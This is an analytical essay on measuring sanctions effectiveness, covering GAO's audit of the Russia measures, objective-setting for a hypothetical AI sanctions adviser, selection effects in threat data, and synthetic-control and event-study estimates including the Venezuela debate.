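The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether the agencies behind the Russia measures had set standards like these. Its *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) concludes that the agencies had no objectives tied to measurable targets.

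The auditors first had to work out what the measures were for. They read nearly 300 press releases that the State, Treasury and Commerce departments had issued between February 2022 and January 2025, along with executive orders and export rules. They also reviewed 87 studies and interviewed officials and 11 outside experts. From this material they derived three broad categories of objective themselves:

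- damaging Russia's economy, including its revenue
- inhibiting Russia's war effort
- holding people accountable for supporting the war or abusing human rights.

When the auditors asked the departments directly, officials gave overlapping but different answers, none of which appeared in any agency document. Treasury officials wanted to deprive Russia of revenue and of key inputs for the war. State officials also mentioned accountability and Russia's use of the international financial system. Commerce officials included cutting off luxury goods to the Russian elite.

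The departments collected data but had no target figure to compare it with. OFAC issued a monthly dashboard on the oil price cap, and Commerce analysed how much export controls had raised Russia's costs. GAO suggests setting a target, either a percentage fall in Russia's oil revenue or a specific fall in its imports of the goods its military needs most. GAO also estimated how far the war and sanctions together had slowed Russian growth, but without a target nobody could say whether the slowdown was enough.

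Officials gave several reasons for the gap. Commerce said the effects of export controls are hard to measure. Treasury pointed to the limited availability of trade data, volatile commodity markets and changing foreign policy guidance. One State office said it already received regular feedback from the National Security Council on what to prioritise. These difficulties are real, but they don't explain why the departments hadn't at least written down their aims.

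Commerce and Treasury agreed with GAO's recommendations, and State partly agreed. As of June 2026, GAO still listed all seven recommendations as open. The State Department economists who had studied the export controls had stopped that work by May 2025 for lack of resources.

The first two of GAO's three categories are forms of constraint, and the third is closer to signalling or punishment. None is about persuading Russia to end the war. A Senate Banking Committee report lists only two key objectives, limiting Russia's revenue and limiting its access to foreign inputs. But the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that firm economic pressure may compel Putin to accept a peace deal. AP's *US Treasury levies sanctions against Russia’s two biggest oil companies* (2025) likewise links new sanctions to Moscow's refusal to end the war. An AI adviser asked whether the Russia sanctions are working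 could use the same facts to answer yes if the goal is to limit oil revenue and no if it is to end the war.

### Four ways to write the objective

Suppose officials have settled on three purposes, and an adviser has scored two packages of sanctions from 0 to 1 for each purpose. The numbers are invented.

| | Coerce | Constrain | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package X | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Package Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

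The simplest objective is a single score, which ranks Y first if it measures only coercion and X first if it measures only constraint. A single score makes the advice easy to explain and test, but the adviser will ignore everything the score leaves out, and Goodhart's law applies to everything it includes.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds up the results. Suppose coercion gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two purposes get 0.2 each:

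- X scores 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28.
- Y scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.34.

The adviser recommends Y. If constraint instead gets a weight of 0.6 and coercion 0.2, X wins by 0.48 to 0.30. With signalling held at 0.2, the packages tie when coercion has a weight of 0.5 and constraint 0.3, so officials only have to agree on whether coercion deserves more or less than 0.5, not on exact weights.

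Equal weights favour X here by 0.40 to 0.37, so they are not a neutral choice. With equal weights, the result also depends on how strictly the adviser scores each purpose. If a stricter scale halved both constraint scores, X would fall to 0.30 and Y to 0.33, and the recommendation would change to Y. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's scales could cause this problem, because a high score is easier to get for constraint than for coercion.

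A weighted sum also lets gains on one purpose offset harm elsewhere. Suppose a third package, Z, scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 but cuts off civilians' medicine. Z gets 0.56 with the first set of weights, so the penalty for the lost medicine would have to exceed 0.22 for the adviser to prefer Y again. Somebody has to choose that penalty, and it is hard to know the right number.

Hard limits avoid this by ruling out some options. If the adviser must reject any package that cuts off medicine, it rejects Z, however well Z scores on everything else. Such limits would matter in practice, because Biersteker and Hudáková report humanitarian harm in 39% of the UN episodes and stronger authoritarian rule in 54%.

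The price cap on Russian oil has a similar structure. From December 2022, companies in the countries that imposed the cap could support the Russian oil trade only if the oil sold for $60 a barrel or less. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's revenue while keeping world energy markets stable. A developer could tell an AI adviser to reduce that revenue as far as possible without raising the world oil price by more than, say, 5%.

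Hard limits make small errors matter a great deal near the boundary. The adviser would accept a forecast rise of 4.9% and reject one of 5.1%, although no forecast of oil prices is that precise. If the limits rule out every option, the adviser should report that, so that officials can decide whether to relax a limit or drop the idea.

The fourth form is a list without a ranking. The adviser shows officials the scores for X and Y and leaves the choice to them. It can still remove any package that another one matches or beats on every purpose. For example, it would remove a package with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, because X equals that package on coercion and beats it on the other two purposes, so no set of weights could rank it above X.

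A list of scores without a recommendation fits Baldwin's point that governments have no common unit of value. But officials still have to weigh coercion against constraint, and they may do it without noticing. The list is also harder to test, because an examiner can check only the scores.

For sanctions, it is probably best to combine these forms. Hard limits can rule out packages that would cause harms nobody is willing to trade off against other goals. Officials can then see a short list of the remaining packages, with a score for each purpose, and a weighted sum can show which priorities would favour which package.

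### Goals that change, and goals that officials leave vague

Even carefully chosen weights go out of date. In early 2022, State and Treasury described severe costs for the whole Russian economy in their press releases. By 2023, agencies were describing narrower aims in several releases, such as reducing Russia's future energy production and its revenue from metals and mining. GAO calls this change slight, but it lists shifting goals among the general obstacles to measuring whether sanctions work. In the invented example, an adviser built when coercion had a weight of 0.6 would keep recommending Y after officials had given up on a concession and cared mostly about constraint.

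The Targeted Sanctions Consortium can handle such changes by starting a new episode. A developer could similarly keep a dated record of the objective and judge each recommendation by the version in force at the time. The record would also show whether a government had lowered its goal after every disappointment. In the Brookings guidebook, Blanchard recommends deciding in advance when to tighten, ease or abandon a sanction. The US sanctions on Cuba were still in force decades after they were imposed, and critics say they offered no way out short of regime change.

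Sometimes officials know what they want but prefer not to write it down. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, describe the "constructive ambiguity" that helps governments agree on a resolution they each interpret differently. Politicians may also announce less than they hope for. Baldwin's example is President Clinton's 1998 threat to attack Iraq, whose stated goal was so modest that Clinton could easily have declared it achieved.

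Senders can also demand more than their declared goal before they ease sanctions. After the Gulf War, the UN sanctions on Iraq were formally meant to make it disarm. But as Jones and Portela recount, the US and Britain said they would veto any weakening of the sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power. Saddam therefore had little reason to think that disarming would bring relief.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that visible ambiguity about the objective also makes a target more likely to wait the sanctions out or try to divide the senders. In the 1990s Libya mobilised African and Arab opposition to the UN measures against it. Sanctions & Security's *Key Research Findings* reports that UN sanctions are most likely to succeed when the Security Council makes a small number of very clear demands. That may be partly because clear demands are more common in easier disputes. Sabatini and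 Isard (2025) describe a related concern that competing goals and exaggerated language create expectations that sanctions can't meet.

Officials who use an AI adviser will find it harder to stay vague about their objective. If they don't supply one, the developers will choose it, or a language model will infer it from the wording of the question. An official who asks a chatbot for "effective sanctions on Russia" hasn't said whether the aim is a ceasefire or lower oil revenue.

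Governments can have good reasons not to put an objective in writing. If a document describing a sanction as mainly for voters at home leaked, it would embarrass the government, and the target would learn that conceding was pointless. Officials can avoid part of the problem by asking for the packages to be ranked under several possible objectives. If the same package comes first each time, they can safely leave the goal vague. If the order changes, as it does with X and Y, choosing a package also means choosing a purpose, whether or not they write it down.

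## Why the recorded cases mislead

Even with an agreed objective and a fair way to score it, an AI adviser would have to learn from past sanctions episodes, which are not a random sample of the disputes in which sanctions could work. A government that expects sanctions to hurt has a reason to give in as soon as the sender threatens them, or to avoid the dispute altogether. The governments that end up under sanctions are therefore mostly those that decided they could resist. This distortion, in which the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones, is called a selection effect.

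Suppose a country threatens 100 governments with sanctions and 40 of them concede at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of those concede later. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20% (12 of 60), while one who counts all threats will find 52%. Neither count includes governments that dropped a plan before anyone threatened them. If there were 50 of those, the country succeeded in 102 of 150 cases, or 68%.

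The 20% figure is relevant to an official whose threat has just failed, and the 52% figure to one deciding whether to make a threat. The 68% figure would be relevant to a legislature deciding whether to keep sanctions powers at all, but nobody can measure it directly because governments rarely announce what they were deterred from doing.

### The bargaining explanation

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) sets out the basic argument. Sanctions hurt both sides. If the target would rather concede than endure them, and believes the sender will impose them, it does best to concede beforehand. If the sender would rather tolerate the target's policy than bear the harm of sanctions, it has no reason to threaten them. When both sides know this and can divide what is in dispute, every threat succeeds and nobody imposes sanctions.

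Since governments do impose sanctions, theorists have had to relax some of these assumptions. In *The success and use of economic sanctions*, Smith (1995) assumes that the sender is unsure how determined the target is and that the target can give in at any moment. Smith expects sanctions to be short, and thinks a target may change its policy before they even begin. In Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou's model (2004), both sides are unsure of each other. In an earlier model by Drezner, both sides are fully informed but expect to quarrel again, so the target fears that a concession now will weaken it next time. The models give different explanations for why sanctions happen, but Drezner points out that they all predict more concessions when sanctions are threatened than after they are imposed.

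*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) describes in detail a 1999 model by Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers. In the model, some targets are weak and would give in soon after sanctions began, while others are tough and would endure them. The sender can't tell them apart. Tough targets always hold out against a threat of sanctions. Weak ones sometimes do too, hoping the sender will take them for tough and back down, so the sender has to impose sanctions some of the time to discourage this bluffing.

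The invented example fits this model if 52 of the 100 targets are weak and 12 of those hold out alongside the 48 tough ones. The sender then faces 60 targets, 20% of them weak. Suppose the sender gains 4 from a concession, loses 1 if sanctions fail, and loses nothing from brief sanctions. Imposing sanctions is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as backing down, so the sender is willing to do either.

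If *V* is the value of a concession to the sender and *C* is the cost of failed sanctions, this balance occurs when the share of holdouts that are weak is *C* / (*V* + *C*), here 1/5. That share is also the success rate of imposed sanctions, and it doesn't depend on how many targets were weak to begin with. If 80 of the 100 had been weak, 75 would have conceded at the threat. Of the 25 holdouts, 5 would have been weak, so the success rate of imposed sanctions would still have been 20%. In this model, a researcher who sees only imposed sanctions can't tell whether half or four-fifths of all targets were weak.

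The sender must also follow through just often enough to leave a weak target indifferent between holding out and conceding to the threat. Suppose a weak target gains 1 if it holds out and the sender backs down, and loses 1 if it gives in under brief sanctions. If the sender imposes sanctions with probability *q*, holding out is worth (1 − *q*) − *q*, which is zero when *q* is 0.5. The sender would therefore impose sanctions on only 30 of the 60 holdouts and drop the other 30 threats. Six of the 30 sanctioned targets would concede, again 20%, and the overall success rate would be 46%.

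### What happens after real threats

Threats are hard to count because a target that gives in has good reason to keep quiet about it, and so does a sender that backs down. Only five of the 116 cases in the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer team's data ended at the threat stage, and the team coded four of those five as complete successes.

Drezner looked for cases where US law forces the government to make its threats in public. The cases include disputes over trade barriers from 1975 to 1994, suspensions of trade benefits over labour standards, and sanctions over environmental rules such as those on fishing. He counted a case as a success only if the target did what it had promised.

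| Subject of the US demand | Ended at the threat | Success rate | Sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The gap runs in the same direction in all three groups, although in the trade group it could plausibly be due to chance. Many of the environmental sanctions that succeeded after being imposed did so within days, once the target realised the US wasn't bluffing.

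Critics might object that disputes over fishing nets reveal little about disputes over wars. Drezner replies that higher stakes would lower the success rate at both stages without changing which stage has the higher rate. That is reasonable, but these cases can't test it. Drezner's other evidence comes closer to security matters. In an earlier study, Drezner found 39 Russian uses or threats of sanctions in the 1990s, 59% of which succeeded. The Hufbauer team's institute had recorded five for the same period, 40% of which succeeded.

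The table's 67% success rate overstates how often threats work, because it covers only disputes that ended at the threat stage and leaves out the 60 threats that failed and led to sanctions. Of all 195 threats, 90 (46%) produced a significant concession before sanctions were imposed, which is barely above the 42% success rate for imposed sanctions.

Morgan and Kobayashi use the fuller count, with 625 threats from the TIES data described earlier. They treat a case as a success if the target gave way fully or partly.

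| | Drezner's US cases | Morgan and Kobayashi's TIES cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Target conceded at the threat | 90 (46% of threats) | 134 (21% of threats) |
| No concession, no sanctions | 45 | 206 |
| Sanctions imposed | 60 | 285 |
| Target conceded after imposition | 25 (42% of imposed) | 93 (33% of imposed) |
| Conceded at either stage | 115 (59%) | 227 (36%) |

In the TIES cases, imposed sanctions succeeded more often than threats. If we apply Drezner's method to them and count only disputes that ended at the threat stage, threats come out ahead again, by 39% to 33%. Anyone comparing the two stages therefore has to check which disputes each percentage includes. In both datasets, most concessions (78% in Drezner's cases and 59% in the TIES cases) came before any sanction took effect, so a record of imposed sanctions alone would miss them.

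Senders also dropped many of the threats that failed, 43% in Drezner's data and 42% in Morgan and Kobayashi's. Some of these were presumably bluffs, but in other cases the sender may have changed its mind or reached a settlement that fell short of a concession.

Other threats target governments that are already under sanction. Nooruddin's *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (2002) gives the example of Brazil, which was under two separate sets of US sanctions at the same time in the late 1970s. A dataset that treats them as independent cases ignores their combined burden on Brazil. The result of a further threat against such a target is a poor guide to how a first threat would turn out, because the target has already shown that it will put up with some pressure. Morgan and Kobayashi don't report how many of their 625 threats were against targets already under sanction.

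### Estimating who gets sanctioned

Nooruddin tried to correct for selection by fitting two equations together, using data on US sanctions since 1945. The first estimates the chance that the US has sanctions on a given country in a given year, based on factors such as the country's region, its trade with the US and whether the two had a military dispute. It uses 3,783 observations, each of one country in one year. The second uses 204 observations to estimate the chance that a sanction succeeds in a given year. Nooruddin also estimated the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

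The estimate was −0.85, with a standard error of 0.13. Unmeasured traits that made a country more likely to face US sanctions also tended to make those sanctions less likely to succeed. Stubbornness would have this effect, since a stubborn government is more likely to provoke sanctions and less likely to yield to them.

The correction also cut the estimated effect of higher costs to the target by about half. This is a warning for an AI adviser, because the link between cost and success was one of the few results that held under all three of the Hufbauer team's labels. In the first equation, countries that did more of their trade with the US were less likely to face sanctions. They may have given in to threats, as the bargaining models predict, or the US may not have wanted to damage a valuable trading partner.

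Drezner found two flaws in Nooruddin's method. It has no threat stage, so a country that yielded to a threat looks the same as one that never had a quarrel with the US. And because Nooruddin counts a success only in a sanction's final year, the embargo on Cuba adds another failure every year it continues. A few very long sanctions could therefore strongly influence the result.

Morgan and Kobayashi ran a similar correction, linking the decision to impose sanctions with whether they succeeded, and got correlations of −1.00 and −0.98. The sign agrees with Nooruddin's, but estimates at or near −1 often mean that the data are insufficient to estimate the correlation precisely, so the direction of the bias is better supported than its size.

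### Targets that never provoke a threat

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case in which the threat of sanctions may work without sanctions being imposed. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, US sanctions have deterred countries from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop existing ones. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher, nearly a dozen countries began a programme between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

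Countries that depended heavily on the US for trade and protection were the most likely to avoid conduct that would draw sanctions. The governments that went ahead and were sanctioned were isolated ones with little to lose. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's poor scores for UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea may partly reflect this selection.

The fall in new programmes could have other causes. Many countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same decades, and a country that depends on the US for its defence has less need for its own bomb, whether or not it fears sanctions. The pattern of who abstained supports Miller's argument better than the fall alone does, but it can't fully separate the fear of sanctions from the benefits of American protection. In an ISSF roundtable, reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject found the evidence on sanctions convincing.

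### A test that the bargaining model failed

If targets and senders assess each other as Morgan and Miers suppose, their behaviour should follow specific patterns. For example, a weak target should be more tempted to hold out when sanctions would be expensive for the sender, because the sender is more likely to back down. Morgan and Kobayashi tested six such predictions.

| Prediction | Result in the main tests |
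|---|---|
| Threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little | Supported, but not clearly once other factors are included |
| Threats succeed more often when the issue matters a lot to the sender | The opposite |
| Senders impose more often when sanctions would cost the target little | The opposite |
| Senders impose more often when the issue matters a lot to the target | No clear effect |
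| Imposed sanctions succeed more often when they cost the sender a lot | No clear effect |
| Imposed sanctions succeed more often when the issue matters less to the sender | No clear effect |

The results stayed much the same when Morgan and Kobayashi left out trade disputes or counted negotiated settlements as successes. They conclude that the model, which Morgan helped create, is wrong about what drives the two sides.

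They suggest that the model is wrong to treat a ban on $3 million of annual trade as costing $3 million every year it lasts. Most of the cost comes early, as firms find other customers, change their business or close, and lifting the ban doesn't undo that cost. Once firms have adjusted, the target has little to gain by conceding. This would also explain Morgan's earlier finding that targets which give in to imposed sanctions do so within months.

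The test treats an issue as important to the sender if the demand concerned military action, territory or weapons supplies, but all three are also on the list of issues important to the target. So when threats over these issues fail more often, it may simply be because targets care about them too.

Other evidence supports the bargaining view. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, found that threats are more successful relative to imposed sanctions when the two sides are less uncertain about each other, as the models predict. The early concessions in the data are real, whatever the reason for them, but a developer who used one of these models to fill in the missing cases would be relying on a mechanism that failed its most direct test.

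### What an adviser would learn from imposed cases

A bank finds out whether a customer would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. If it trains a model on past borrowers, the data include no outcomes for the applicants the bank rejected, who probably differ from the borrowers in ways the application forms don't show. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Sanctions data have the same problem, since researchers see what imposing sanctions achieves only in cases where a sender chose to impose them.

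In the 100-target example, an adviser trained on the 60 imposed cases would estimate a new threat's chance of success at 20%, when the true figure is 52%. It might then tell officials to try something riskier. It can also rank targets wrongly. Suppose half of the 100 targets depend heavily on trade with the sender.

| | Trade-dependent targets | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 50 | 50 |
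| Concede at the threat | 36 | 4 |
| Sanctioned | 14 | 46 |
| Concede after sanctions | 2 | 10 |
| Success rate among imposed cases | 14% | 22% |
| Success rate among all threats | 76% | 28% |

The totals are the same as before, but a model trained on the imposed cases would learn that trade dependence makes a target less likely to concede, because the dependent countries that were willing to concede had already done so before sanctions were imposed. Officials who followed the model's advice would pick the wrong targets, and testing it on other imposed cases would not reveal the error.

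Adding threats to the data would correct this error, but not the bias that arises when officials act on information the dataset lacks. Two countries may have the same trade figures and type of government, while intelligence reports suggest that only one has a cabinet close to splitting. If officials impose sanctions on that country and succeed, the model will overestimate the chance of success against the other. Nooruddin's result suggests that the opposite bias is more common in US cases, with sanctions falling on countries that are harder to coerce than the recorded data indicate.

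Drezner notes that senders may consider sanctions but never threaten them because they expect them to fail, so the missing cases aren't all successes. Counting these cases would make the true success rate lower than the rate in the threat data, so a developer can't correct every estimate by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

### Options that no sender has tried

Some combinations of target and measure have no recorded outcomes, because governments will not sanction countries at random to see what happens, the way a bank can lend to a few applicants at random.

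Suppose senders have frozen the assets of 40 small economies but never those of a large one. Two models could fit those 40 cases equally well, yet one could give a freeze on a large economy a 10% chance of success and the other 60%. Holding back some of the 40 cases as a test won't show which model is right, because those cases are all small economies too. Collecting 40 more cases from the same senders wouldn't help much if they still avoid large targets.

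An adviser will produce a number for the large economy anyway, and it will look just like the numbers for the small ones. Developers could require the adviser to report how many past cases resemble the proposal, and to decline to give a single figure when there are none. It could still give the range of effects that the data allow. That range would often be too wide to settle the matter, but officials would at least know that the proposal had no close precedent.

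An option's absence from past cases doesn't show that it is bad. Senders may have avoided it because it was unwise, illegal at the time or unpopular with an ally, or they may not have thought of it. A model trained to imitate past decisions would avoid the option too, without distinguishing between these reasons.

### How the advice changes the next cases

Once officials act on an adviser's recommendations, they affect which cases enter the record. In the trade-dependence example, the adviser would steer threats towards targets that are less dependent and more resistant. More of the new threats would fail, and a model retrained on the results would predict that sanctions are weak everywhere.

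The advice could also destroy the credibility that made earlier threats work. In the invented example, imposing sanctions on a holdout succeeds only 20% of the time. An adviser that looked at each case separately might recommend sanctions only when the chance of success was better than even, so officials would drop every threat that met resistance. The 40 weak targets that used to concede at once would soon notice and hold out too. The adviser would have avoided 48 failures but lost all 52 successes. In Morgan and Miers's model, a sender has to impose some sanctions that will probably fail in order to keep its other threats credible.

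An adviser that recommends threats too often could cause the same collapse. Weak targets in the example do better by holding out when the sender enforces less than half of its failed threats. Suppose an adviser recommends more threats because they are easy to make, and officials make twice as many, but the government can only enforce as many as before. The share of failed threats it enforces could then fall below half, and every weak target would stop conceding.

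Real governments would probably react more slowly and less uniformly than this, and Morgan and Kobayashi's results give little reason to think that targets calculate so precisely. Still, a test on past cases can't detect either problem, because the targets in those cases were responding to senders without the adviser.

Credibility also depends on whether the sender will lift sanctions when the target complies. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief after a nuclear bargain, with export credits and clearer legal rules to encourage business to return. An adviser that kept recommending further demands after each concession might gain something in the current dispute but weaken the sender's credibility in the next one.

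### Finding threats in company documents

Some of the missing evidence may be in what companies tell their investors. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) used language models to search for it. They collected 359,297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with financial analysts, and 131,242 J.P. Morgan analyst reports on individual companies.

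A language model first screened each document for discussion of any effect of tariffs or sanctions on the company's business, and flagged 30,181. Longer prompts then covered who had applied the pressure, to whom, and how the company had responded. A separate question covered whether the company was changing its plans because of measures already in force or measures that might come later.

Separating current from future effects makes this approach useful for studying threats. In April 2019 the machinery maker Caterpillar reported $70 million in tariff costs for the quarter, which the model recorded as a current effect. In December 2024 executives at Dollar Tree, a discount retailer, said they could respond to possible new tariffs by bargaining with suppliers or dropping products, which the model recorded as a future effect only. Across all companies, concern about future tariffs far exceeded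 concern about existing ones in late 2024, after Donald Trump's second election, but a dataset of imposed measures would have no entries for those months.

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the same project, compared the models' answers with those of human readers on a random sample of 500 documents from 2025, but only on whether tariffs affected the company. Three models agreed on 469 documents. Among those, they missed 23 of the 210 that the humans had marked as affected and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 259. The researchers used the human answers to correct their estimate of the share of documents in which tariffs affected the company, raising it from 37% to 44%.

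So the models undercount even on an easy question. In the 2025 paper, they made more errors on finer questions, such as which country imposed a tariff and exactly how the company reacted. The human results in the presentation don't cover whether a measure is current or future, the distinction that matters most for counting threats.

Companies also leave things out. Of 100 Chinese companies on US export control lists, the models found only 25 that had ever discussed export controls. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it faces no pressure. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the dataset has included earnings calls from few Russian companies. The researchers turned to analysts' reports on whole sectors to fill that gap, but the missing calls are another selection effect, which removes the most heavily sanctioned targets.

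The larger limit is that these documents describe companies, while most sanctions research is about concessions by governments. Dollar Tree's plans show that a threat had economic effects before anyone carried it out, but not whether Mexico or China changed a policy because of it. An adviser could use such data to estimate how much a threat costs the target's firms and how soon they adjust, which Morgan and Kobayashi think researchers have neglected. Learning whether the threat worked would require matching it to a government's decision. If a government avoided a threat by quietly abandoning a plan, its companies would have nothing to report.

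## Estimating what would have happened without the sanction

A sanction can damage the target's economy without changing its policy, so the two effects need separate estimates. Each estimate depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the target without the sanction. Nobody can observe that, so researchers approximate it with other countries, other periods or other parts of the same country. They have workable methods for estimating economic damage, although their results still vary widely. They can often give only a wide range for the effect on policy.

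### Synthetic control

When no single country resembles the target closely enough, researchers can build a comparison from several. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unsanctioned countries that matches the target before the sanction and is used to estimate what would have happened to it without the sanction. *Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (2025) describes a well-known early example, in which the Basque Country's GDP per head fell about 10 percentage points relative to a synthetic region without terrorism after violence broke out in the late 1960s.

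*Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (2026) sets out the calculation and applies the method to Iran. The researcher chooses a weight for each comparison country, multiplies that country's outcome by its weight and adds up the results. The estimated effect is the target's actual outcome minus this sum. Suppose a synthetic target is 60% country A, which grows by 3%, and 40% country B, which grows by 1%. The synthetic target grows by 2.2%. If the real target shrinks by 1%, the estimated effect is −3.2 percentage points.

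That gap equals the effect of the sanction only if four things are true:

- The mix would have kept tracking the target if there had been no sanction.
- The sanction did not affect the comparison countries.
- Nothing else important happened to the target at the same time.
- The target's economy did not start reacting before the date from which the researcher counts.

A close match in the years before the sanction supports the first assumption but can't prove it. Sometimes there is no close match. *The Economic Costs of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023) built a synthetic Ukraine for self-employment that worked fairly well, but no mix of countries tracked Russia's figures closely enough. An automated system would need a rule for stopping when the match is poor, because the software will always produce some set of weights.

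### The Russia estimate

GAO used synthetic control to estimate how the events of 2022 affected the Russian economy. It matched Russia to other countries on eight indicators averaged over 2017 to 2021, including growth, inflation and income from oil. It left out countries that sold more crude oil to the EU after the invasion, since they may have profited from Russia's lost sales, and it left out Venezuela because it was also under sanctions. The resulting synthetic Russia was 38% Poland, 24% Mexico, 21% Azerbaijan and 12% Saudi Arabia, with Algeria making up most of the rest.

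Russia's growth in 2022 was 6.3 percentage points lower than synthetic Russia's. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditors repeated the calculation for 15 other countries, treating each in turn as if it were Russia. They report a p-value of 0.06, or one in 16, the lowest this test could give with 16 countries. The gap stayed between 5.4 and 7.6 points when they varied the comparison countries one at a time.

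In 2023 and 2024 Russia grew 2.5 and 1.2 percentage points faster than the synthetic version, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even if growth returns to normal after a fall, the economy may still be smaller than it would have been without sanctions. A separate GAO estimate put Russia's shortfall in GDP per head at $584 in 2022, $232 in 2023 and $43 in 2024, though the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mexico and Poland made up 87% of the synthetic Russia in that estimate, and oil income was 1.8% of its GDP, compared with 7.8% of the real Russia's, which weakens the comparison in years when oil prices moved sharply.

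GDP may also be a poor measure of a wartime economy. Russia's military spending rose from 3.6% of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 7.1% in 2024. A State Department official told the auditors that building tanks raises GDP but is not a productive use of resources.

The estimate's main limitation is that it treats the invasion, the sanctions and everything else that happened to Russia in 2022 as one event. GAO acknowledges that it could not separate them. The sanctions may have caused only part of the 6-point gap, or they may have caused more than 6 points of damage if war spending was supporting growth at the same time.

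The comparison has two further problems. Poland borders Ukraine and took in many refugees, so the war probably affected its economy too. Russia had also been under Western sanctions since 2014, so the synthetic Russia is modelled on a country already under sanctions. At best, the estimate covers what changed in 2022. An AI adviser would be wrong to quote it as the total effect of sanctions on Russia. The Iran study has a similar limitation, since it estimates the effect of a "confrontation regime" that combines tighter sanctions with wider isolation.

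### Averages over many sanctions

An event study lines up many sanctions by the year each one began, then estimates the average difference between sanctioned and comparison countries in each year before and after. If growth falls from 4% to 1% in the sanctioned countries and from 3% to 2% in the others, the estimated effect is −2 percentage points, because growth fell by 3 points in the first group and 1 in the second.

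This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that growth in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sanctions. Researchers can check whether growth in the two groups was diverging before the sanctions began. This check won't detect a sudden shock, such as a coup that causes both a recession and sanctions within weeks.

In *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2020) applied this method to 158 countries between 1960 and 2016. They compared countries under US, EU or UN sanctions with countries that had only been threatened with them, reasoning that governments in a dispute with a sender have more in common with each other than with governments that are not. Sanctions lowered growth in GDP per head by 1.32 percentage points in the first year and 1.50 in the second. This left GDP per head about 2.8% lower, and it did not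 recover within three years after the sanctions ended. In the same data, a major armed conflict lowered annual growth by a little over 2 points.

The two groups had not diverged noticeably in the three years before sanctions, which supports the view that sanctions caused the later harm. But the harm varied widely between sanctions. Most of it came from sanctions during the Cold War and from financial sanctions. The harm in the first two years also came mainly from sanctions that lasted at least three years, so the average effect is a poor guide to sanctions that end quickly.

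The choice of comparison group also matters. Rodríguez (2023), in *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts*, points out that some threatened countries escaped sanctions because their leaders changed course, which may be why their economies did better. But a threat alone can scare off investors, and if the comparison countries have suffered this way, the estimate of the sanctions' harm is too low.

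Other researchers have reached very different figures. Djankov and Su (2024) report in their survey, *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, that a 2015 study by Neuenkirch and Neumeier put the total loss from multilateral sanctions at 25.5% of GDP over ten years. A 2022 study of more than a thousand sanctions found a loss of 0.39% and no long-run effect. The studies cover different sanctions and periods, so both could be roughly right. An adviser that took its damage estimate from one study would be off by a factor of about 65 if the other fit the case better.

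### The dispute over Venezuela

Studies of a single country don't necessarily settle what would have happened without sanctions either. In August 2017 the US barred Venezuela's government and its state oil company from raising new debt in American markets, and in January 2019 it froze the company's US assets and banned Americans from dealing with it. Venezuela lost nearly three-quarters of its GDP between 2013 and 2020, and economists have argued for years about how much of that loss the sanctions caused.

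*Economic Sanctions as Collective Punishment* (Weisbrot and Sachs, 2019) argues that sanctions deepened Venezuela's crisis and made it almost impossible to stabilise the economy. It uses Colombia's oil production to estimate what Venezuela's would have been without sanctions. *Impact of the 2017 sanctions on Venezuela* (Bahar, Bustos and colleagues, 2019) replies that the two countries' output had moved together only in the short period Weisbrot and Sachs plotted, which began in 2013. Venezuela's output fell by 24% between 2005 and 2016, while Colombia's rose by 91% between 2005 and 2015.

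As a demonstration, Bahar and colleagues replaced Colombia with the other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Venezuela's collapse then appeared to start in January 2016, well before the sanctions. They don't trust that comparison either, and doubt that any adequate one exists. Other events also hit the oil industry around the time of the first sanctions. Within three months of them, the government had arrested 65 executives of the state oil company and put a general with no relevant experience in charge.

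The argument resumed in 2026, partly over whether to count 2017 as a year before sanctions. Three economists had counted it that way and calculated that 52% of the fall in GDP came before the sanctions. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, counts 2017 as a sanctions year, which lowers the figure to 35.6%. Neither choice is quite right, because the sanctions began in late August of that year.

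Rodríguez also calculates that the economy shrank by an average of 6.7% a year from 2013 to 2016 and 23.5% a year from 2017 to 2020. The break is less sharp in the annual figures. The first average includes a year of slight growth, and the economy had already shrunk by 17.0% in 2016, before shrinking by 15.7% in 2017. The quarterly figures support Rodríguez's case better, because the decline eased in the first half of 2017 and sped up from the third quarter.

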